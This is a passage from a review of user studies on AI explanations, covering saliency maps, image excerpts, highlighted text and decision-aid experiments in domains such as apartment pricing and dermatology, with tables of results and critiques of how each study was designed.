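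The ratings followed the same pattern as the errors and response times. This is more encouraging than the result of the food study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people preferred the explanations that helped them less. However, the raters here had an easier question to answer. They knew the right category and only had to judge whether they could see it in the excerpt, a task they had just practised. Nobody asked them whether the excerpt would help them assess the network.

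Where a comparison was possible, the network, like people, did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. It recognised no indoor scene from a 5% excerpt, whereas people given a choice between "office" and "dining room" were usually right.

Excerpts based on other people's gaze or drawings affected participants and the network differently. Participants did about equally well with both kinds, though for objects they were slightly faster with drawing excerpts and rated them slightly higher. The network recognised 80% of the objects from drawing excerpts but only 35% from gaze excerpts. The two kinds showed similar content, but the gaze excerpts often consisted of several separate blobs. Müller and colleagues suspect that the fragments and their sharp edges made recognition harder for the network, while people ignored them. They propose testing this, for example by showing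 the network its own explanations as blobs.

For objects, the network also did better with the human drawings than with the XRAI or Grad-CAM explanations of its own decisions. One might expect the opposite if the two methods had found the regions on which it relied most. However, the result is only weak evidence against their faithfulness, because a network may behave oddly on pictures that are 95% black.

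The 5% cut-off had a large effect on the ranking. When the researchers enlarged the excerpts in steps for the network, XRAI went from useless for indoor scenes to the best of the four at about 25% of the area. Above 30%, the right category was among the network's top five guesses about nine times out of ten. For objects, enlarging the XRAI and drawing excerpts made the network worse. The human participants saw only 5%, and they might also have found the XRAI excerpts much easier once the desk around the dark square became visible. XRAI's top 5% of an indoor scene is hard to recognise, but the table doesn't show that XRAI explains indoor scenes badly, because a looser threshold might be enough to fix the problem.

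The experiments also had no full-picture condition, which would have been easier than any excerpt. They compare ways of reducing a picture but don't show whether a reduced view helps anyone. The set of pictures was small, and each participant saw parts of the same photograph four times. Because the word came first, participants had something specific to look for, which made the task easier than naming a picture unaided.

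### When people choose what to keep

Human choices did well in these experiments but worse in an earlier study, *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019). The study involved 377 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and 300 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each photograph was divided into small regions.

The experiment had two stages:

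1. Workers who knew what object a photograph contained selected the regions that mattered for recognising it. For three neural networks, the researchers ranked the same regions with SHAP.
2. Workers saw the regions of a photograph one at a time, starting with the most important according to either people or one of the networks, and tried to name the object. A good selection was one that led to the right name after few regions.

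In a photograph of women in kimonos, people ranked the kimono regions first. The networks also ranked faces and hands highly. This kind of context often helped workers in the second stage. Zhang and colleagues report that some networks outperformed the human selections in about 25% more images, in part because people were poor at choosing useful regions from the surroundings. They suggest that people may use more context to recognise things than they realise, but say this needs further experiments.

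This is the clearest case in which a simplification by people made a task harder for other people. Those who simplified the pictures kept what each picture was about and dropped what would have helped someone who did not yet know. The finding is narrow, however. Participants had to name an object, not a scene, and the advantage held for only some of the networks and far from all of the images. Zhang and colleagues also used only photographs that all the networks had classified correctly, six from each of 50 classes. This probably favoured the networks, because their choice of regions may be less helpful when they are wrong.

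Müller and colleagues question how the first group made its choices, because anyone asked to pick the regions most relevant to an object will start with the object, whether or not they would use those regions to recognise it. Recording eye movements during classification avoids this problem, and the gaze excerpts in their own experiments included much of the context. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Their drawing excerpts also came from people who deliberately marked what was relevant, and for lighthouses and windmills these excerpts mostly showed the object, yet they produced the fastest responses and only 4.2% errors.

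The difference in tasks may explain more. Someone who has just read "lighthouse" can check the top of a tower against the word without seeing the coastline, but someone who must name an object from a patch of patterned cloth has many possibilities to choose from, and a face or a hand narrows them down. If so, removing the context does the most harm when the viewer doesn't know what to expect and the object is hard to identify from its parts. No study has varied both factors, so this remains a guess from comparing experiments that also differed in their pictures and in how much they revealed.

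*Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014) compares how well people and a computer model labelled small segments cut out of photographs. People did worse than the model when they saw the segments alone, but better once both had information about the rest of the picture, such as the type of scene and boxes around the objects. The extra information seemed to confuse people when they labelled "stuff", the field's term for material without a definite shape, such as grass or sky. So context usually helps people identify an isolated region, but it can hurt for some categories. Participants received this context as labels and outlines, not by seeing more of the photograph.

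In other cases, the surroundings are little help: water or branches can't be used to tell apart two bird species that live in the same place. Müller and colleagues describe a study by Rong and colleagues (2021) in which people looked at close-up pictures of two very similar bird species. Their gaze located the distinguishing feature more precisely than the explanation methods did, and a network could classify the birds from a smaller area of the picture when human gaze determined that area.

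The engineer is like the first group of workers in the kimono experiment. She knows that the photograph shows a bird, so a mask that shows only the bird looks complete to her. A colleague who receives only the mask has to identify the species without seeing the pond.

### Connected regions and scattered pixels

Two masks can show the same share of a picture, one as a single patch and the other as thousands of separate dots. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, recruited about 3,200 crowd workers to compare explanation methods whose masks differ in this way. They adapted an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, an explanation method selected the parts to uncover.

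Workers first saw the 5% of pixels with the highest values and a list of possible answers. Each time they chose a wrong answer or "I don't know", the software uncovered more pixels, until they chose the right answer or had seen the whole picture. The pictures showed 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal.

The researchers compared four methods and a random order of pixels. The simplest method, the plain gradient, measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. SmoothGrad averages this over several noisy copies of the picture, and guided backpropagation modifies the calculation so that edges stand out. These three produce fine-grained maps, whereas Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid, so it mostly uncovers connected patches.

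To score a method, Lu and colleagues plotted the share of correct answers against the share of pixels shown and took the area under the curve:

AUC = Σ ½ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)(aᵢ + aᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the share of pixels shown at step i and aᵢ is the accuracy at that step. In an invented example, accuracy is 0 with no pixels shown, 0.6 with a quarter of them, 0.8 with half and 1 with all. The area is 0.075 + 0.175 + 0.45 = 0.70. A worse method with accuracies of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 at the same steps scores 0.525.

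They also ran automatic tests with a classifier in place of the workers. One was the familiar test of removing the highest-ranked pixels, in which a lower area is better. The table compares its results with those for people.

| Method | People, food | People, animals | Removal test, food | Removal test, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
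| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.072 | 0.054 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.059 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.140 | 0.137 |

People did best with Grad-CAM on both sets of pictures. On the food pictures, the removal test ranked Grad-CAM last, behind random pixels. Removing many scattered pixels in effect adds noise, which can mislead a network for reasons unrelated to what it normally uses. Lu and colleagues think this is probably why the test agreed so poorly with people. The automatic test closest to the human results kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest, so its images resembled those the workers saw.

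Lu and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM probably did well because its regions are connected. This is plausible because a patch of fur or a whole eye gives a viewer more information than the same number of pixels scattered as dots. But they did not vary connectedness separately, and Grad-CAM also uses a different part of the network from the other methods. An experiment could isolate the effect by showing the same number of pixels from a single map, once as patches and once as dots.

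Connectedness only partly explains the results for the 5% excerpts. XRAI also produces connected regions, yet people still struggled with its indoor scenes. Gaze excerpts were often fragmented, but people did as well with them as with the more compact drawings. Connectedness seems to help until a viewer can make out a recognisable part, after which it matters more which part it is.

The scoring method also affects how well the result applies to real displays. In the example above, the upper half of the scale contributed 0.45 of the first method's 0.70 and 0.40 of the second method's 0.525. Most masks used for validation show much less than half of the picture. A designer who plans to show 10% should compare the accuracies at 10%, because the total area may favour a method whose advantage appears only when more of the picture is shown.

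The ranking needed few answers per picture. Each combination of picture and method had ten judgements, but when the researchers reduced the average to 0.3, leaving most combinations with none, the two best methods kept their places. On the animal pictures, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, which were already close, swapped places. Many quick judgements spread over many pictures can rank methods reliably, even though one worker's judgement of one picture may not be reliable.

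### Highlighted words

Explanations of text models usually highlight words in colour, with a stronger colour for a higher attribution. The words stay readable, so a viewer only has to read the strength of the colour. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, found that people often misread it. They showed crowd workers highlighted sentences in English and German and asked how important particular words had been to the model. Word length, position and other features unrelated to the attribution influenced the answers. Length may have an effect because a longer word has a larger coloured area at the same strength of colour.

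The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers to estimate how far people will over- or underrate a given word, and used it to adjust the colours in advance. Suppose two words both have an attribution of 0.5, but the model predicts that viewers will read the long one as 0.6 and the short one as 0.4. The software then lightens the long word and darkens the short one until the predicted reading is 0.5 for both. As an alternative, they replaced the colours with a bar chart, in which the height of each bar shows a word's importance. Both approaches reduced the influence of some of the distorting features.

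The bar chart is easier to check than the adjusted colours because its bars still show the computed values. The colours are also corrected for an average viewer, who may differ from the person at the screen. If the software then applies a threshold to the adjusted values, the long word in the example could fall below the cut-off and disappear while the short one stays, although the model gave both the same weight. Applying the threshold to the original attributions before the correction avoids this.

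## Decision experiments: predicting a model, catching its errors and using its advice

Decision experiments test whether an explanation helps people perform a task better. Participants receive a model's output, an explanation or both, and give an answer that researchers can mark as right or wrong. Most of these experiments randomly assign participants to different explanations of the same outputs, so a difference in scores comes from the explanation.

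An explanation can make decisions worse by showing too little, showing too much, or persuading people to follow the model when it is wrong. Each problem has different signs. If a display leaves out something people need, adding it back should help. If it shows so much that people overlook an important detail, pointing out that detail should help. Persuasion raises scores on cases the model gets right and lowers them on cases it gets wrong, so the effect may not show in the overall average.

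### Predicting the model's output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation task in which 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a classifier would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs with known results: six in which the classifier had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each example and, independently of this, half saw the classifier's scores. Participants never saw a map for the photograph they were predicting, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

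People predicted 60.7% of the results correctly with maps and 55.1% without (F(1, 60) = 4.19, p = 0.045). The gain is less than one photograph in 14, and the p-value is just below the usual 0.05 limit. The classifier's scores made no significant difference, and people were no more confident with maps than without.

Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs the researchers had chosen. They correctly predicted 79.4% of its successes, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures in their conclusion, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. Both sets of figures fit the overall averages if the higher ones describe only the group shown maps. In that case, the maps helped almost entirely with predicting errors, although participants still predicted errors less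 accurately than they would have by guessing. The researchers caution that their design does not support conclusions about each type of outcome.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features that the classifier seemed to respond to, 83.9% of those named by the group with maps were features that a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. The share was 54.6% in the group without maps, who more often mentioned the background or colours. A saliency map can't mark the contrast or lighting of a whole photograph, because these belong to no particular region. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps draw attention away from such features. If so, the maps leave out information that no threshold can add. The maps for missed animals also highlighted almost nothing, so they didn't help explain why the classifier had failed.

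That experiment did not measure how faithful its maps were. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled this. They showed 200 people curves overlaid with a heatmap and asked whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the curve, where a peak meant A and a valley meant B. The rest of the curve varied randomly, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look. The highlighted area overlapped the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group, and the remainder lay on the neighbouring part of the curve. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without it.

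| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Compared with full overlap, accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% overlap (95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher), 14.6 points lower at 70% and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The data rule out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. Accuracy seems to fall in a step rather than in proportion to the error, but the experiment does not show where the step occurs.

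The averages don show how sharply participants were split. With full overlap, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. So a less faithful heatmap mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it, and many didn't work it out even with a perfect one. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could describe the right pattern afterwards. The others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have understood it but been unable to explain it.

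People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. In the group with full overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, where predictions were close to guesswork, 40% and 37% still agreed. At full overlap, ratings of the explanation correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43; otherwise the correlations were mostly near zero. Self-ratings were therefore informative only when the explanation was faithful, and the people giving the ratings can't check whether it is.

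Baer and colleagues had no group without a heatmap, so they cannot tell whether the poor heatmaps misled people or simply did not help. They also moved the highlighting sideways, whereas a threshold that is too strict cuts away part of the decisive stretch, so these percentages cannot be used to set a safe cut-off.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, studied the length of explanations. Each explanation was a set of written rules, for instance about what an alien likes to eat in different situations. Participants saw the rules, a situation and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed, so they were verifying the output rather than predicting it. The researchers recruited 600 people for six experiments, half about recipes and half about medicines. In the experiments on length, the rule sets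 had 2, 6 or 10 lines.

Each extra line in the rules added 3.8 seconds to a correct answer about recipes and 3.3 seconds to one about medicines, so going from two lines to ten added about half a minute. Satisfaction, rated on a ten-point scale, fell by 0.17 points per line for recipes and 0.19 for medicines. Accuracy changed much less. It tended to fall as the rules got longer (p = 0.004 for recipes and p = 0.0001 for medicines), but only the result for medicines remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed practice questions, which may be why longer rules affected time more than accuracy. Someone checking hundreds of explanations before a deadline might make more mistakes rather than take longer.

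Narayanan and colleagues also tested a way to make rules more compact. A rule set can define a new concept, for instance that coughing or checking the news means "windy", and then use "windy" in later rules. People answered 15.3 seconds faster on recipes and 11.8 seconds faster on medicines when the rules spelled out the full condition each time, although the researchers had expected the defined concepts to be quicker to read. Grouping several parts under a new name shortens an explanation, but the reader then has to find and remember what the name covers. Supernodes in attribution graphs may make readers do similar extra work, although none of these experiments used graphs.

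Explanations are easy to apply when they are short rules that fully determine the answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether saliency maps help when people have to work out the rules themselves. The researchers recruited 43 people with machine learning experience and analysed the answers of 42. In one task, participants saw photographs and chose which of two models was more likely to judge correctly whether each contained a bus or train. The researchers had trained one model on mislabelled photographs, so that it detected cars. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer.

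Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues tested an artificial ideal explanation that followed simple rules. When participants chose between two models, the difference between the models' maps always revealed the right answer. In the blurring task, the map marked a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train and the photograph contained one. If the model had detected nothing, the map was a random scatter. Some groups saw explanations only with the 32 training examples, while others also saw them during the test.

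| Explanation | When shown | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Training | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Training | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal | Training | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal | Training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

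After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without explanations. With about six people per group and margins of error around 10 points, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, so it is weak evidence that maps don't help. The 75.6% score of people whose map showed the right answer is more informative. Nobody had told them the rules behind the map, and their interpretations varied widely.

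The written comments suggest that the maps made a simple pattern harder to notice. In the blurring task, when the model had found no bus or train, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without explanations described this, but only one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. One person with Grad-CAM thought that the model looked for "streaks of similar colour". People may have missed the pattern across photographs because the maps gave them something to interpret in each one. In the other task, the ideal maps helped people notice the car detector. Of those who saw these maps, 41.7% described its behaviour, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. These percentages come from very few people.

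### Noticing when the model is wrong

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of simple and transparent models, with 3,800 participants in four experiments. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight features of each apartment, and the same predictions.

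The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After ten practice apartments, the groups with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

An invented example shows why such a case is hard to catch. Suppose the model adds $300,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. It prices an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 750 square feet at $1.65 million. Someone who can see the weights can check the sum and find it correct. The explanation is completely faithful to the model, but nobody would pay $300,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, and the display doesn't draw attention to that.

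Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, even though its estimates were more accurate than their own. On the two unusual apartments, people corrected the model less if they had seen its weights. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels and got much the same results.

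In the third experiment, people gave an estimate before they saw the model and another one afterwards. This allows a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

If someone starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and ends at $1.3 million, the weight of advice is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. This measure did not differ meaningfully between people who saw the weights of the two-feature model and people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. However, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments. They may have been more likely to notice that the apartment was odd because they had looked at it before the weights appeared.

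Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this idea in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a note that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Without the note, people who saw the weights once again corrected the model less than people who did not see them, but with the note this difference essentially disappeared. This is good evidence that too much information caused the harm, because people could correct the model once the note pointed out the relevant detail. It does not quite rule out persuasion, since a warning may also make people trust a prediction less.

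The same experiments support simplification up to a point. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices. If people are shown a model's weights, showing fewer seems better. But the display with two weights was complete, because that model used only two features. Its rounded predictions also matched those of the eight-feature model for every apartment. The experiments did not test a chart of only the two largest attributions of an eight-feature model, which would look just as simple but leave out the other six.

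People can often check a model's answer about a photograph against what they know. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half judged ImageNet pictures from 1,000 varied categories, and the rest judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. A third of the photographs had a correct label and a third had a wrong one. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

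One group saw only the confidence score. Two groups also saw a heatmap, made with Grad-CAM for one group and Extremal Perturbation for the other. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of the image that most raises the class score. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the image, as measured by the classifier. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

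| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the conspicuous-object map, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. The conspicuous-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, was about as useful as a heatmap meant to explain it. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often mark the main object whether or not the label is right. By contrast, three photographs of the predicted species can show at once that the bird being classified has the wrong colours.

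The researchers report that visual explanations reduced people's accuracy on dogs. The significance tests support this for Extremal Perturbation and the nearest examples, but not for Grad-CAM. The results also changed when the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the dataset. People shown the nearest examples then had the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. People shown heatmaps did worse than that program, but so did people who saw only the confidence score. The shortfall therefore comes from involving people who can't tell the breeds apart rather than from the heatmaps.

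Showing people the nearest examples harmed their decisions about dogs on one mix of images and helped on the other. This would happen if explanations persuaded people to accept the model's labels. Nguyen and colleagues found that people shown explanations did tend to accept labels more often, except those shown the conspicuous-object map. Accepting more labels leads to worse decisions when two thirds of them are wrong and better decisions when most are right. On adversarial dog pictures, people tended to agree with the wrong label more when they were also shown a heatmap or examples, and the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

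The researchers also checked whether standard automatic scores predict how well people do. The scores were the overlap (IoU) between a thresholded heatmap and a box around the object, whether that overlap exceeds 0.5, and whether the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the box (the "pointing game"). For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21, the largest of which accounts for about 5% of the variation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often decided correctly even though the heatmap missed the object. All the images in this analysis had correct labels, so the correlations concern how often people accepted a right answer and leave open whether a better-fitting heatmap helps people catch a wrong one.

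In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the six shown nearest examples were correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps. The difference was in the same direction as in the ImageNet results, but these groups are too small to determine whether experts use heatmaps better than other people.

### Deciding with the model's advice

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect the diagnoses that doctors and members of the public make with a model's advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below are from the preprint.

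In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph once with an AI's advice and once without. The AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. Depending on their group, people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, or also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows the change in accuracy with the AI, in percentage points.

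| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation that brought a larger gain when the AI was right also brought a larger loss when it was wrong, which is the pattern persuasion produces. The written explanation's extra loss compared with the bare prediction was significant (p = 0.035). Grad-CAM stayed within a point of the bare prediction in both columns. By overall average alone, the written explanation would be the best of the four, but it led to the most overreliance.

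The written explanations could convince people even when they were poor. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, people did better with written explanations than with heatmaps or similar images, and this advantage was most noticeable among explanations with low ratings. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues report that the texts rarely invented symptoms, but often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. GPT-4V wrote the texts, but a separate classifier made the diagnoses. The texts gave reasons for each diagnosis without describing how the classifier had reached it, so they could be plausible without being faithful.

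In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with 34 skin conditions in the pool. Without the AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They benefited most when they saw only the AI's prediction. The physicians were also less likely than the lay participants to be misled by the AI's errors. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu concludes that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

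That may be true, but the two parts don't cleanly compare experts with beginners, and Xu and colleagues say the parts are not directly comparable. The lay participants were right about 70% of the time without help, so wrong suggestions could replace many correct answers. The physicians, who were right 11.5% of the time, had few correct answers to lose, however much they trusted the AI. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which better isolates the effect of experience.

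In both groups, when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion together with the photograph did worse than those who made their own decision first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a possible remedy, an interface that makes users commit to a first diagnosis before it reveals the AI's. The third apartment experiment used the same order and had a similar benefit, though probably because people took in the details of the case before the model's weights could distract them.

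A saliency map may make little difference to specialists reading scans. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of eight studies, 15.7% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

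For someone who only wants a diagnosis, these results support showing just the prediction and perhaps its confidence. Showing the engineer with the slider only the prediction would keep a persuasive picture from misleading her, but it would also give her no way to discover that her classifier relies on the water.

### Why the results conflict

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. In the apartment experiments, the same display made people better at predicting the model and worse at correcting it. People had to follow the model's calculation to predict its output, but they could catch its mistake only by looking at what the calculation left out. A good score on a simulation task is therefore no evidence that an explanation will help people find errors.

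But the task can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues set the same task for ImageNet and for dog breeds and got opposite results for the nearest examples. People's prior knowledge also mattered. Most people can tell everyday objects apart, so a few examples of the predicted class let them reject a wrong label. They can't do this with similar breeds, where the examples make the wrong label look reasonable.

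The share of cases in which the model is wrong also matters, and it varies a great deal. It was 17% for Xu and colleagues' lay participants, 57% for Alqaraawi and colleagues, and 67% for Nguyen and colleagues. If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, the overall effect of advice is:

overall change = p × (gain when right) − (1 − p) × (loss when wrong)

For the written explanations of skin photographs, p was 10/12, which gives 0.83 × 13.4 − 0.17 × 21.1, or about +7.7 points, compared with about +4.7 for the bare prediction. With the error rate that Nguyen and colleagues used, p would be 1/3, and the same reactions would give −9.6 points for the written explanation and −6.9 for the bare prediction. The ranking reverses when p falls below about 58%, even if the explanations and people's responses to them stay the same. People would probably become more sceptical of an AI that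 was usually wrong, so the real crossover may lie elsewhere. The formula also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

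## Studies in which people set the threshold or filter themselves

In most experiments so far, the researchers decided how much of an explanation to show. When viewers decide for themselves, they can start with as much detail as they can handle and add more when they need it, but they can also arrange the evidence to suit what they already believe.

Some controls, like the engineer's slider, change only the picture and leave the model, its output and the attribution the same. Others change what the model works with, so its output can change too. Most of the evidence about accuracy comes from controls that rerun the model, so it is less relevant to sliders like hers.

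### A slider on a picture of a bird

Panigrahi and colleagues made mock-ups of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and prototypes, which are image regions that a model has learned to treat as typical. They presented each kind in four ways, which gave 12 mock-ups:

- a static view with no controls
- a filter, in which a slider hides or shows parts of the explanation by importance
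- overlays, which show the name or position of a bird part when the viewer points at it
- counterfactuals, in which six menus change features such as the colour of a wing, and the explanation and prediction update

The filter adds or removes whole concepts or prototypes, and for heatmaps it grows or shrinks a binary mask. All 24 participants tried every mock-up, spending about two minutes on each. There were six participants for each combination of high or low knowledge of machine learning and of birds.

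Participants agreed significantly more with the statement "There was too much information provided" for the filter than for the static view (p = 0.015), even though the filter hides information. This could mean that the slider added to their load, but the interviews suggest otherwise. Twelve people said that controlling the amount of information made the explanations less overwhelming, and four said that the filter gave more information than the static view without being too much. Perhaps people counted all the pictures that the slider produced.

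The researchers found no significant difference in rated understanding of the model, but the questionnaire in their appendix has no statement about understanding. The closest statement is "It was difficult to read the explanation", so this result may be about readability. Participants significantly preferred overlays to the static view, but the paper reports no such preference for the filter.

Eight people used the filter to remove detail and seven to add it gradually. Six liked that it ranked the bird parts for them. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend making the controls optional, so the default view has to show enough for a first interpretation without overwhelming anyone. They base this advice on what participants said and did, as the study did not compare different defaults.

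The researchers acknowledge that their interactive and static versions were not directly comparable. Only the static heatmap had a colour gradient, so any difference between the versions could come from the mask instead of the slider. They reported ratings and comments, but not how often people correctly named the most and least important parts. The study is good evidence that people like having control over detail, but it doesn't show whether a slider helps anyone find a fault in a real model.

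### Controls that rerun the model

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues let people steer a bird classifier. The classifier divides a photograph into 49 patches and compares them with patches in the 50 most similar training photographs. Its explanation shows five training photographs of the predicted species, with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, users could choose which patches the classifier compared and see the new prediction, as often as they liked. In one example, the classifier compared only patches of the body and misclassified a cardinal as a summer tanager. It classified the bird correctly once the user added the beak.

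The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original label, which was wrong in about half the cases. They were right 73.57% of the time with steering and 72.68% with the static explanation, a difference that was not significant. When the label was wrong, they did no better with steering (59.39% compared with 60.13%). Participants' scores varied a good deal, so such a small study could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

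The results with steering depended on what the classifier did next. The last column follows from the accuracies in the paper, because rejecting a wrong label counts as a correct decision.

| Original label | Prediction after steering | Correct decisions | Accepted the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong label | 75.21% | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% | 47.45% |
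| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11% | 37.89% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43% | 34.57% |

People accepted a label more often when the classifier repeated it, by about 16 percentage points for correct labels and 10 to 13 for wrong ones. They seem to have treated the repetition as confirmation, although a classifier can make the same mistake with several sets of patches. The evidence for this is indirect, because photographs that kept the same label may also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they show the bird.

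Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering had little to add because most of the birds were centred and easy to see, so the classifier was already using good patches. They expect it to help more in complex scenes, which they did not test.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran much larger experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Participants used defendants' records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in another. In the third task, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options. All the models were weighted sums of features, like the apartment-price models, and the explanations used those weights, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the findings.

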